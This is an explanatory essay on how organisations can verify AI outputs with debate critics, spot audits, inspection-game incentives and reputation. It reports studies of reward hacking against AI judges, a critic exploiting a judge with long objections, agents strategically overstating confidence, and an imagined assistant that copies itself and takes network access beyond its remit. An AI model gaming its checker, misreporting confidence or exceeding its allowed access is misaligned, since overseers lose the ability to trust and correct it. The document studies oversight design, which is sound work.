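Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They asked AI judges whether solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles were right. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard from an AI critic as well as the solution's author, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference.

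The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested its objections. It did not help when the judge merely summarised them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique, so a company could get most of the benefit from a single critique. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but a company could test for both conditions on outputs whose quality it already knew.

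Debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative procedure in which two AI advisers worked through their disagreement. For one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, while stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse.

### When the producer learns to please its checker

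These experiments used models that had already finished training. Developers also use AI judges during training, adjusting a model so that it gets higher scores. The model may then learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. In the debate version, the same model played both author and critic. The author's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won, and the critic received the remainder.

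Without a critic, the model's scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. With debate, accuracy also held steady after its peak. This probably matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

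The critic could also learn to exploit the judge. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the author's answer was correct. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of at most 150 words, but a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

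An organisation could run several AI checkers on every output for very little money. The benefit depends on whether they miss the same faults. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, the share both miss is 10% multiplied by the chance that the second misses a fault the first missed. The table shows the result for 1,000 faults.

| Chance that the second checker misses a fault the first missed | Faults that both miss |
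|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 10 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 100 |

Agreement between checkers can be misleading when they miss the same faults. Suppose there are 100 faults and both checkers find the same 90. The method for estimating the total number of faults from the overlap between two reviewers gives 90 × 90 ÷ 90, or 90, so it would leave out the ten that neither checker found.

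AI systems can make the same mistakes for several reasons, including similar training data and methods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes and that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that recent models, when tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, preferred their own output to better human work. A company that used such a model to choose between the model's draft and a person's could end up with the worse one.

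Catalini and colleagues use this problem to argue against letting AI verify AI. In their model, an organisation uses either a human check or an AI check, whichever is cheaper. The AI check gets cheaper as computing power grows, so nearly every task eventually appears affordable to verify. But if the checker shares the producer's blind spots, the AI agents can drift further from what people intended while the reported share of verified work stays high.

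This is a good reason to distrust a simple count of AI-checked outputs, but the conclusion depends on how closely the errors match. The model assumes that shared errors greatly speed up the drift, but doesn't estimate by how much. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, because adding a critic made the judge more reliable even though the author and critic were the same model and the judge came from the same family. A model can apparently find some of its own mistakes when training rewards it for doing so. AI systems that deliberately hid each other's mistakes would be a different problem.

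An AI checker can also change whether a human check is worth paying for. Suppose 100 outputs contain ten faults, each of which costs $1,000 if missed. A person finds six at a cost of $20 per output, while an AI checker finds five at a cost of 50 cents per output. If their errors are independent, the person would find three of the five faults the AI missed. Including the cost of missed faults, using both would then cost $40.50 per output, compared with $50.50 for the AI alone and $60 for the person alone. But if the AI's five faults are all among the person's six, adding the person catches only one more. Using both would then cost $60.50 per output, so the AI alone would be cheapest, even though it misses more faults than the person.

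To find out which case applies, the company needs a sample of outputs whose faults it knows from another source, such as careful expert review, planted errors or later results. Checkers from different developers may share fewer errors, although the company would have to measure that too. A test that runs the code, or a calculation that compares an invoice with bank records, is less likely to repeat a language model's mistake because it works differently.

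## Spot audits

The random sample in a spot audit has two purposes, and an audit can serve one well and the other badly. The sample lets an organisation estimate the quality of the outputs nobody checked. It also gives the producer a reason not to cheat, because any output could be checked.

### Estimating an error rate

If a system fails on a share p of its outputs, the chance that n random checks find no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1% and n is 300, that chance is about 5%, so a company that finds no faults in 300 random checks can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. More generally, n checks with no faults give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n at the same confidence. One fault among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

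The number of checks a spot audit needs hardly depends on the number of outputs. The team with 40 hours a week for review could make 300 one-hour checks in seven and a half weeks, and the result would be about as informative whether the team produced 400 outputs a week or 400,000. Spot audits therefore save the most checking where output is growing fastest.

Spot audits save much less work when failures are rare and serious. To support a claim that a system fails less than once in a million outputs, a company would need to check about three million outputs and find no failures. At an hour per check, that would take one full-time reviewer more than 1,400 years.

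The bound also covers only faults that a check can find. If each check catches 60% of faults, 300 clean checks support a failure rate below about 1.7%, not 1%. The bound applies only to outputs like those sampled, so a new model version or customer group calls for a new sample.

Checkers can estimate accuracy slightly more precisely with the same number of checks if they first sort outputs by the model's stated confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested this on a multiple-choice exam where GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had answered 80.54% of questions correctly. With 200 human checks, divided in proportion to the number of answers at each confidence level, the estimate was typically off by 2.46 percentage points. Giving every level the same number of checks raised the typical error to 4.56 points, because it used too many checks on levels with few answers. A plain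 random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points and would need about 260 checks to match the proportional method. Sorting therefore saves about a quarter of the checks, but rare failures would still take many checks to measure.

### Making cheating unprofitable

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated an offence as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. The same reasoning gives a minimum audit rate. Suppose a supplier of AI-written reports can save an amount g on each report by secretly skipping its own tests. The customer audits a share a of the reports, and an audit detects the cheating with probability d. A supplier that gets caught loses the gain and pays a penalty F. On average, cheating earns

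g − a × d × (F + g),

so it stops paying once

a ≥ g ÷ (d × (F + g)).

If g is $10, F is $90 and audits always detect cheating, the customer has to audit 10% of reports. If they detect it only half the time, the customer has to audit 20%. If d is below 10%, even auditing every report is not enough.

A higher penalty can replace some of the audits. If F were $990, auditing 1% of reports would be enough when detection is certain. But a supplier with only $500 in assets would not be deterred by the rest of the fine, unless it had put up a deposit that it would forfeit. False findings of cheating also weaken deterrence. If audits detect half of the cheating but wrongly condemn 10% of honest reports, and each mistake costs an honest supplier $90, the minimum audit rate rises from 20% to about 24%. The honest supplier would also lose about $2.20 per report on average, and would probably add this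 to its price.

Deterrence does not directly reduce honest mistakes. If a supplier already takes all reasonable care, a larger fine cannot reduce its errors, although it might if the supplier can afford more testing.

When the producer is an AI model, a penalty matters only if it affects how the model behaves. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply Becker's reasoning to language models. They define a model as having an incentive to do something if its training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not it reasons about rewards. A company that fines its supplier $90 therefore gives the supplier a reason to improve the model, but the fine itself does not train the model.

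### Auditing the claims that pay

An auditor can save more by basing the chance of an audit on what the producer reports. Economists study this as costly state verification, in which one party knows the facts and the other can learn them only by paying for a check.

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) explains why many loans have a fixed repayment. Suppose a borrower owes $100 and examining the borrower's accounts costs the lender $10. A borrower who pays in full has nothing to gain by lying about profits, so the lender needs to examine the accounts only when a borrower claims to be unable to pay. If one borrower in ten makes that claim, verification costs an average of $1 per loan instead of $10.

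Townsend's main result concerns audits that either always or never follow a given report. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that random audits can do better. A borrower who could repay $100 but pays only $60 gains $40 by lying. If a borrower who gets caught must pay the missing $40 plus a $40 penalty, the lender has to examine just over half of such claims to deter the lie. The average cost falls to about 50 cents per loan. Mookherjee and Png also found that rewarding people whose reports an audit confirms can be worthwhile.

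The theory suggests auditing the reports that benefit the reporter. If a coding agent earns credit only for finished work, "finished" is the claim to audit most often. Reports of failure still need some audits, in case a model gains by declaring difficult tasks impossible.

A model can also report its confidence less honestly when something depends on the figure. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that language-model agents systematically overstated their confidence when a higher figure helped decide who got a task. The paper proposes a scoring rule, backed by audits, that gives agents the highest payoff for reporting their true confidence. Agents exaggerated much less when they had help calculating their payoffs, but this was also true under the simpler rule used for comparison. The guarantee applies only if the chance of an audit does not depend on an agent's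 stated confidence and the agents do not collude.

A company that audits only the outputs its model is unsure about would therefore reward the model for sounding certain. Confidence can also be inaccurate without deliberate exaggeration. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe in which random audits could outperform audits chosen by confidence when the confidence was inaccurate and the errors were correlated. To estimate an error rate, a company can more safely group outputs by confidence and check a random sample from every group, because exaggeration then makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

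### When the auditor also has a choice

Becker's condition treats the audit rate as given. In practice, an auditor who rarely finds anything has good reason to stop looking, and a producer who expects the audits to stop has good reason to cheat, a situation economists call an inspection game.

Agarwal and colleagues analyse a version with two AI models, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to have them checked. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, pays for each audit, and pays an extra cost for auditing a good answer. In equilibrium, the share of aligned answers, meaning those where the solver does not cheat, is

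(catch reward − audit cost) ÷ (catch reward + false-positive cost).

Suppose the catch reward is 10, the audit cost is 2 and false positives carry no extra cost. If 20% of answers are bad, an audit earns 20% × 10 = 2 on average, which equals its cost. If fewer answers were bad, auditing would cost more than it earned, so the auditor would stop and the solver would start to cheat. If more were bad, the auditor would check everything and the solver would stop cheating. In equilibrium, 80% of answers are therefore aligned. Raising the audit cost to 5 lowers the aligned share to 50%, because half of the answers must now be bad for an audit to break even. A higher audit cost therefore leads to more cheating, even though the auditor checks the same share of answers as before.

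The solver's penalty does not appear in the formula and affects only the audit rate, which in equilibrium equals the solver's gain from cheating divided by its total loss when caught. With a gain of $10 and a total loss of $100, the auditor checks 10% of answers, the same minimum as in Becker's condition. If the loss doubles to $200, the auditor checks 5%, and the solver cheats as often as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result around 1990, and it became known as the paradox of penalties.

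In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, including work by Heiko Rauhut, higher punishments reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but they also deterred offenders more than it predicts. A larger penalty may therefore still reduce cheating, although part of its effect is to reduce inspection.

The paradox disappears if the auditor can commit to an audit rate in advance. The table compares outcomes for 1,000 answers with and without this commitment. It assumes that cheating gains $10, being caught loses $100, catching a cheater earns $10, an audit costs $2, and audits always detect cheating.

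| | Auditor decides each time | Auditor commits to 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers audited | 100 | 110 |
| Cost of audits | $200 | $220 |
| Answers with cheating | 200 | 0 |
| Cheating caught | 20 | 0 |

Commitment removes all the cheating for an extra $20. Larger penalties now help too, because doubling the loss to $200 would let the auditor commit to auditing just over 5% and spend half as much.

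The commitment is hard to keep because a successful programme finds nothing. A manager who sees $220 spent on 110 clean audits may well cut the budget, and cheating would return. A company can make such a cut harder by having software send a fixed random share of outputs to reviewers, or by writing the audit rate into a contract. It can also pay someone else to audit and reward them separately for catching faults, but that person could collude with the producer. The auditor may also fail to look properly, which sentinel tasks are meant to reveal.

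In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) work out which audit rates an organisation should commit to when claims have different values. The agents are people applying for things such as welfare benefits or loans, not AI systems. Das, Yu and Zhang assume that when several patterns of behaviour are equally good for the applicants, they settle on the one that is worst for the organisation, which is the sense in which the agents are adversarial.

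For example, suppose a benefit pays $100, $200 or $400 depending on need, everyone is entitled to at least $100, and the penalty for a false claim is twice the amount claimed. If the agency audits a fraction a of $200 claims, a person entitled to $100 who claims $200 expects $200 − $400a. This equals the $100 from an honest claim when a is 25%. For a false $400 claim, the break-even rate is 37.5%. The agency can therefore ignore $100 claims and audit slightly more than 25% of $200 claims and slightly more than 37.5% of $400 claims. At exactly those rates, applicants would gain the same by lying as by being honest, so they might lie. Das and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a perfect set of rates does not always exist, but they give a fast method for getting as close as anyone likes. The best policy may also tolerate some lying when audits cost more than they save.

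They prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits can never make the organisation worse off in this setting. This does not contradict the paradox of penalties, because their organisation commits to its audit rates first. They also find that adjusting the rates to the pattern of claims brings no advantage under certain assumptions, one of which is that no single applicant can affect that pattern. That assumption is reasonable for a welfare office but would fail if copies of one AI model submitted most of the claims.

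### Training a solver and an auditor together

AI models learn gradually, so a solver and an auditor may never settle into the equilibrium. The auditor checks less often as the solver improves, the solver then gets worse, and the cycle starts again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller change both models' rewards during training to try to keep the solver honest with few audits.

The test used two copies of a small coding model from the Qwen family, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail, or declined to object. After each round of training, the controller chose among eight reward schemes, favouring those that had recently produced good results but sometimes trying the others.

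On new problems, the share of answers that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed near 60% when the rewards were fixed or when the solver trained without an auditor. The improvement partly carried over to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, where the share was 56.75%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward schemes.

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, it solved fewer problems overall than the model trained with that fixed scheme, but it was right more often when it answered. During training, the auditor caught fewer faults than under the fixed scheme. The researchers ran each method only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

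The experiment is also weak evidence about reducing verification, because it used the problems' own tests to decide whether each program was right. Outside such exercises, a company would have to pay to find that out. Agarwal and colleagues propose a procedure for these cases, which they did not test in the experiment. An AI auditor screens every answer and sends the suspicious ones to a judge, who could be a person. The judge also reviews a random share of the rest. If this review exposes a fault, both the solver and the auditor lose reward, so the auditor cannot do well by staying silent. The procedure draws the random sample only after the answer and the auditor's verdict are fixed, so an AI trying to recognise an audit has fewer clues.

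Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and the judge finds that 60 of them are wrong. The judge also reviews a random 90 of the 900 unflagged answers and finds three wrong. Since the judge reviewed one in ten unflagged answers, those three represent about 30 errors, and the best estimate of the total is 90 errors, or 9%. The raw error rate among judged answers, 63 out of 190 or 33%, overstates the problem because the judge saw every flagged answer. This method takes 190 checks instead of 1,000, but the estimate is rough, since one more or one fewer error in the random review would change it by ten.

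Random review deters cheating only if the penalty is large compared with the gain from cheating and the auditor flags bad answers more reliably than good ones. If the auditor mostly flagged good answers, and the judge sometimes condemned them by mistake, the solver could do better by cheating.

### Roads and tax returns

Good field evidence shows that audits change people's behaviour. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors were certain to examine their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate what the materials and labour should have cost.

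Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28%, in the villages that expected an audit. Raising the audit rate to 100% thus removed less than a third of the missing spending. In Becker's condition, d × (F + g) was apparently still smaller than g for many officials. This is plausible, because an auditor who finds incomplete receipts may be unable to prove theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to relatives, which suggests that some switched to favouritism that the audits did not punish. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on missing spending, on average.

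In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. The next year, it sent some taxpayers letters threatening a 50% or 100% chance of an audit. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Neither affected income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, because almost nobody was hiding it.

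Independent records did more than audits to keep tax returns accurate for most Danish income, because the tax authority could automatically compare every return with them. A company could do something similar with AI by keeping logs of payments, file changes and messages on systems that the AI cannot edit. If an agent says it ran the tests, the company can check the logs for the test run.

Both experiments involved people who already knew what an audit was and had something to lose, so the results are better evidence about the firms that supply AI than about the models.

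### From full approval to a weekly sample

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the pilot reduces checking in three stages.

| Stage | Doctor's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
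| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Reviews the AI's prescriptions daily, after it has issued them |
| Final stage | Reviews a sample every week |

If the doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, that would support a serious error rate below about 3%. Another 500 reviews with no serious errors would, on their own, support a rate below 0.6%. After that, evidence accumulates more slowly. A weekly sample of 20, for instance, would take 15 weeks to reach 300 checks, a long wait for a new estimate if the company had just updated its model.

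These figures may be enough for acne creams, because the system can choose only from approved treatments, offers no oral medicines and does not cover severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. At that rate, the doctors could expect up to four disagreements among the first 100 patients and would have to decide which mattered.

The pilot also preserves some deterrence. The state's contract with Nolla Health, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm, so a patient who suffers such harm can still sue. The auditor's incentives are less reassuring, because one of the doctors overseeing the pilot is also the company's chief medical adviser. The agreement does allow the company to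 share data with state-vetted outside auditors, whose findings would be more independent.

An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can approve others in that class on its own. If clinicians found no errors in those 250, the error rate for that class would probably be below 1.2%. Starting again with each class is sensible, since success with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of success with antidepressants. In the second phase, the company samples 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Despite these checks, Utah's medical licensing board called in April for the pilot's immediate suspension.

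A random sample of ordinary patients also reveals little about people who try to trick the system. The Utah Department of Commerce's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that outside testers found potential weaknesses when they deliberately attacked the system, although the state judged that safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users. If one user in 100,000 attempts an attack, a sample of a few hundred cases will almost certainly include no attacks. Having testers attack the system on purpose is a better use of the same hours.

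### Harm that an audit finds too late

Whether a spot audit is suitable depends on how long the harm remains reversible compared with how long the audit takes. A doctor who finds an unsuitable acne cream in a weekly review can usually tell the patient to stop using it. But if a reviewer finds that an AI agent has deleted the only copy of a database, or published a method for making a weapon, the reviewer can only try to prevent it from happening again.

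Irreversible harm also weakens deterrence, because a cheat may need to succeed only once. If a theft would bring in $1 million and the thief has only $90 to lose, an auditor with perfect detection would have to check more than 99.99% of transactions to deter the theft, so it is simpler to require advance approval for every transaction.

A delay can sometimes make a harm reversible. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 payments a day, and its bank holds each one for two days while staff check a random 100. If a software fault affects 5% of the payments, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them, and the bank can then freeze the whole batch. But if only one payment is faulty, the chance of sampling it is 10%. Any payment large enough to ruin the bank would therefore need a person's approval before the money leaves.

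## Reputation

Customers who catch a supplier skipping its tests may take their future orders elsewhere, a loss that is usually larger than any fine. If the supplier has enough future business at stake, customers can rely on its work without inspecting most of it, even where no contract or court could enforce its promises.

### The premium that makes honesty pay

Suppose a supplier of AI-written reports earns a premium of $10 a week, meaning $10 more than it could earn from any other use of its staff and equipment. It could gain an amount g this week by secretly skipping its checks, but all its customers would then find out and leave for good. If the supplier values a dollar next week at δ dollars today, the premiums it would lose are worth

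10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Honesty pays as long as g is no greater than the value of the lost premiums, which is $190 if δ is 0.95. A weekly discount of 5% is far higher than an ordinary interest rate, but it can include the chance that the business ends for some other reason, such as a competitor's better product.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, concluded that ordinary price competition can undermine quality. If competition drives the price down to cost, a supplier has nothing to lose and will cheat for any gain, even when every customer hears about it at once. Buyers who want good quality therefore have to pay more than it costs to produce. Adam Smith made a similar observation in 1776 about goldsmiths, who earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals.

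A price premium attracts new firms, which would normally cut prices until the premium disappeared. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms instead compete by spending on things that would be worthless if the firm closed, such as advertising its name. An expensive advertisement may contain no information about the product, but it shows customers that the firm has something to lose.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium has to be. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the price as

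cost of good quality + r × (cost of good quality − cost of minimum quality),

where r is the interest rate between one sale and the next. The difference in brackets is what a cheat saves. For AI work, much of it is the cost of checking. Suppose a report costs $2 to generate and another $48 for the supplier's expert to check. If r is 5%, the premium is $2.40 and a checked report sells for $52.40. A new supplier with no reputation can charge only $2 for its first report, even if it spends $50 on it. Its later premiums are worth $2.40 ÷ 0.05, or $48, which exactly repays that loss.

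The supplier still has to check every report, so reputation saves only the buyer's own check. That is worth paying for only if the buyer is worse at checking than the supplier. A buyer who can check a report for $48, as the supplier can, would do better to buy the $2 version and check it, for a total of $50. A buyer who lacks the expertise and would have to spend $80 on a check saves almost $30 by paying the premium.

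### The Maghribi traders

One customer's future orders may be too few to keep a supplier honest. Suppose the supplier sells once a year to each of 52 customers. If a cheated customer leaves without telling anyone, the supplier loses $10 each year, starting a year from now. At the same weekly discount, those losses are worth about 75 cents today. If the customer tells the other 51 and they all leave, the supplier loses the full $190.

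The best-known historical example of such sharing comes from the eleventh-century Mediterranean. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from Muslim lands west of Egypt who saved the cost of travelling by asking one another to sell goods in distant ports. An agent in Palermo could tell a merchant in Cairo that the goods had sold for less than they had, and keep the difference. Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders prevented this through a coalition. Members hired only other members as agents, and they refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member, although an agent could cheat a known cheat without damaging their own reputation.

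In Greif's model, even a merchant who was not a victim would find it too expensive to hire a known cheat who was good at the job. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little future income to lose, so the merchant would have to pay more to keep that agent honest. Each merchant therefore prefers an agent with a clean record, and nobody has to enforce the boycott.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, disputed Greif's history. They returned to the traders' letters, which survived in a Cairo synagogue's storeroom for discarded writings. The letters show merchants forming legal partnerships, going to Jewish and Muslim courts, and doing business with outsiders. In some disputes the authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed.

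Greif published a rebuttal the same year. In the later journal version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce agreements. The case is therefore poor evidence that reputation can replace courts, though still reasonable evidence that traders used both.

Greif's model does not depend on the history, but it assumes that news of cheating reaches everyone quickly and accurately. It also assumes that a cheat cannot return under a new identity, which was a fairly safe assumption among merchants who knew one another's families.

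### Coming back under another name

Klein and Leffler made the same assumption in a footnote, where they ruled out a dishonest firm returning to its industry under a new name. If the supplier in the example could return and regain its full premium after four weeks, it would lose only

10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴),

or about $35. Any cheat worth more than that would pay, and the supplier could repeat it under one name after another.

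In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied cooperation among strangers who could easily change names, as many could on the auction sites and support forums of the time. In their model, players meet at random. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gets anything. When names are permanent, players can cooperate fully by punishing anyone with a record of cheating. But if players can change names freely, someone can cheat, take a new name and cheat again, as long as others treat newcomers well.

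Players can stop this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means cooperating for a while with established players who take advantage of them. Cheating then gains a player 1 point but sets them back 2 in the next round, when they lose a point instead of gaining one. Honest newcomers also lose points this way. Friedman and Resnick prove that this loss is unavoidable if names are free and a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, because no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation.

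The dues can be large. In the supplier example, customers would have to withhold the premium from every new name for 15 weeks to deter cheating worth $100. A fee of $155 for each new name would be quicker and would bring the amount at stake back to $190, but it would also keep out honest suppliers who expected to earn less than the fee.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is for an issuer to grant each person only one certificate per online community. The certificate hides the holder's real name but links everything the holder does in that community to a single record. The issuer has to be able to tell applicants apart, which is possible with people. But one person can run thousands of copies of an AI agent, so a certificate for each agent would restrain nobody. The issuer would have to certify the person or company running the agents.

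### When a good name is worth cashing in

Even a reputation that takes years to rebuild may fail to keep an agent honest, because it also brings in more business and so gives the agent more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent whose reputation has a level, meaning how good its ratings are, and a maturity, meaning how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business clients entrust to the agent. In the paper's simulations, the amount of business is the square root of the product of level and maturity. An agent with 0.9 for both gets 0.9 units of business, while one with the same level but a maturity of 0.1 gets 0.3.

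In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of what clients have entrusted to it and starts again with a poor reputation. In the paper's standard simulation, the fee is 6% of the amount entrusted and the agent can steal 70%. Suppose clients entrust it with $1,000 a period, restarting costs $150, and the new identity earns almost nothing. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9, continuing to work honestly is worth $60 ÷ 0.1, or $600. Stealing brings $700 − $150, or $550, so the agent stays honest. If its good record doubles the amount entrusted to $2,000, honest work is worth $1,200 and stealing brings $1,250, so the agent steals.

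A more patient agent does the opposite. With a discount factor of 0.95, honesty beats stealing by $650 when business is $1,000 and by $1,150 when it is $2,000, so a better reputation makes the agent safer. Gatta and colleagues prove that when reputations change slowly and the agent has put up no deposit, the dividing line is

fee ÷ (1 − discount factor).

A growing reputation increases the agent's temptation to steal if the share it could steal is above a threshold, which here is 60% for the less patient agent and 120% for the more patient one.

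Clients could respond by limiting how much they entrust to one agent. In the example, the impatient agent stays honest with up to $1,500. But each client would need to know how much the others had entrusted to the agent, since it could rob them all in the same week.

An agent's incentive to steal also depends on how the marketplace records the theft. If the theft counts as one more bad review, and each new review has a weight of 10%, a review of zero lowers a rating of 0.9 to 0.81, and the agent's business falls by only about 5%. In the simulations, agents generally had reason to steal in fewer situations when cheating forced them to start again from nothing. An agent on a marketplace that records theft as an ordinary review might therefore prefer to keep its old name.

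Gatta and colleagues have not yet tested the model on data from real markets. The model also assumes that an agent maximises its income. This assumption naturally fits the person who runs an AI agent and collects the money, but it may poorly describe the AI model doing the work.

### A public registry of AI agents

Early evidence about how reputation works among AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reviews on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can review it. The only firm restriction is that an agent's owner and authorised operators cannot rate it, but they can get around this by opening another account.

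For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the launch in late January 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only about 12,000 had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Many of the rest were placeholders with no file.

To find fake reviewers, the researchers traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagged groups of reviewers with the same original source of funds. The table shows what they found on each blockchain.

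| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviewed agents with no reviews left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding does not prove that reviewers are fake, because a company might set up accounts for many unrelated users. But the largest groups gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, one after another, which looks automated. Between 98.7% and 100% of reviews, depending on the blockchain, came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

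Scores were also easy to change. For the typical agent, a single top rating was enough to raise the average above 90 out of 100. The standard sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, so an attacker could ruin a score just as easily. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

The fake reviews sometimes lowered agents' scores. Among agents that still had reviews after filtering, removing the flagged ones typically lowered scores by 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some operators may simply have been generating activity. Little money was at stake, as the typical agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, though that is still 259 times the cost of a review.

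ERC-8004 leaves the filtering of reviews to outside services, most of which do not exist yet, so these results describe a young system without its intended defences. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, limiting the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds, and tying each review to a real payment. The median would limit the effect of a single extreme rating, but it would do little on BNB Smart Chain, where flagged accounts wrote 96% of the reviews. An operator could get around a payment requirement by paying its own agent from a second account and getting nearly all the money back. The requirement works better if the marketplace keeps part of each payment.

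### Weights, versions and owners

A mechanic's reputation helps customers predict the quality of the next repair and gives the mechanic something to lose. For an AI system, these two functions may require separate reputations that belong to different entities.

The quality of a model's output depends on its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its instructions and the tools it can use. Copies with the same setup tend to make the same mistakes, so one customer's bad experience is useful evidence for others using that setup, and a detailed record can build up within days. But the record becomes less relevant whenever the developer updates the weights or the company deploying the model rewrites its instructions. To predict quality, customers therefore need a record for the exact version and setup they will use.

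Incentives work poorly when they are tied to a version. In the $10 example, a version's future premiums are worth about $64 to the supplier eight weeks before its replacement, and nothing in its final week. If customers judge the supplier by its own name, the full $190 stays at stake through every update. The supplier can also act on complaints by changing the instructions, adding checks or switching to another model.

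ERC-8004 provides an even weaker form of identity. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's blockchain identity, which can last indefinitely, from its economic identity, meaning the person or firm that would bear the consequences. The blockchain records only the blockchain identity. These identities can also be transferred, so a stranger can buy one with good reviews. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them, so even the account that first received an agent's identity may have no role in running the agent.

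*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how hard it can be to find the responsible party. In its imagined example, set in 2030, a person lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, brings in cheaper models from another company and consults an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheaper models no longer exist, and nobody will claim the copy that approved the connection.

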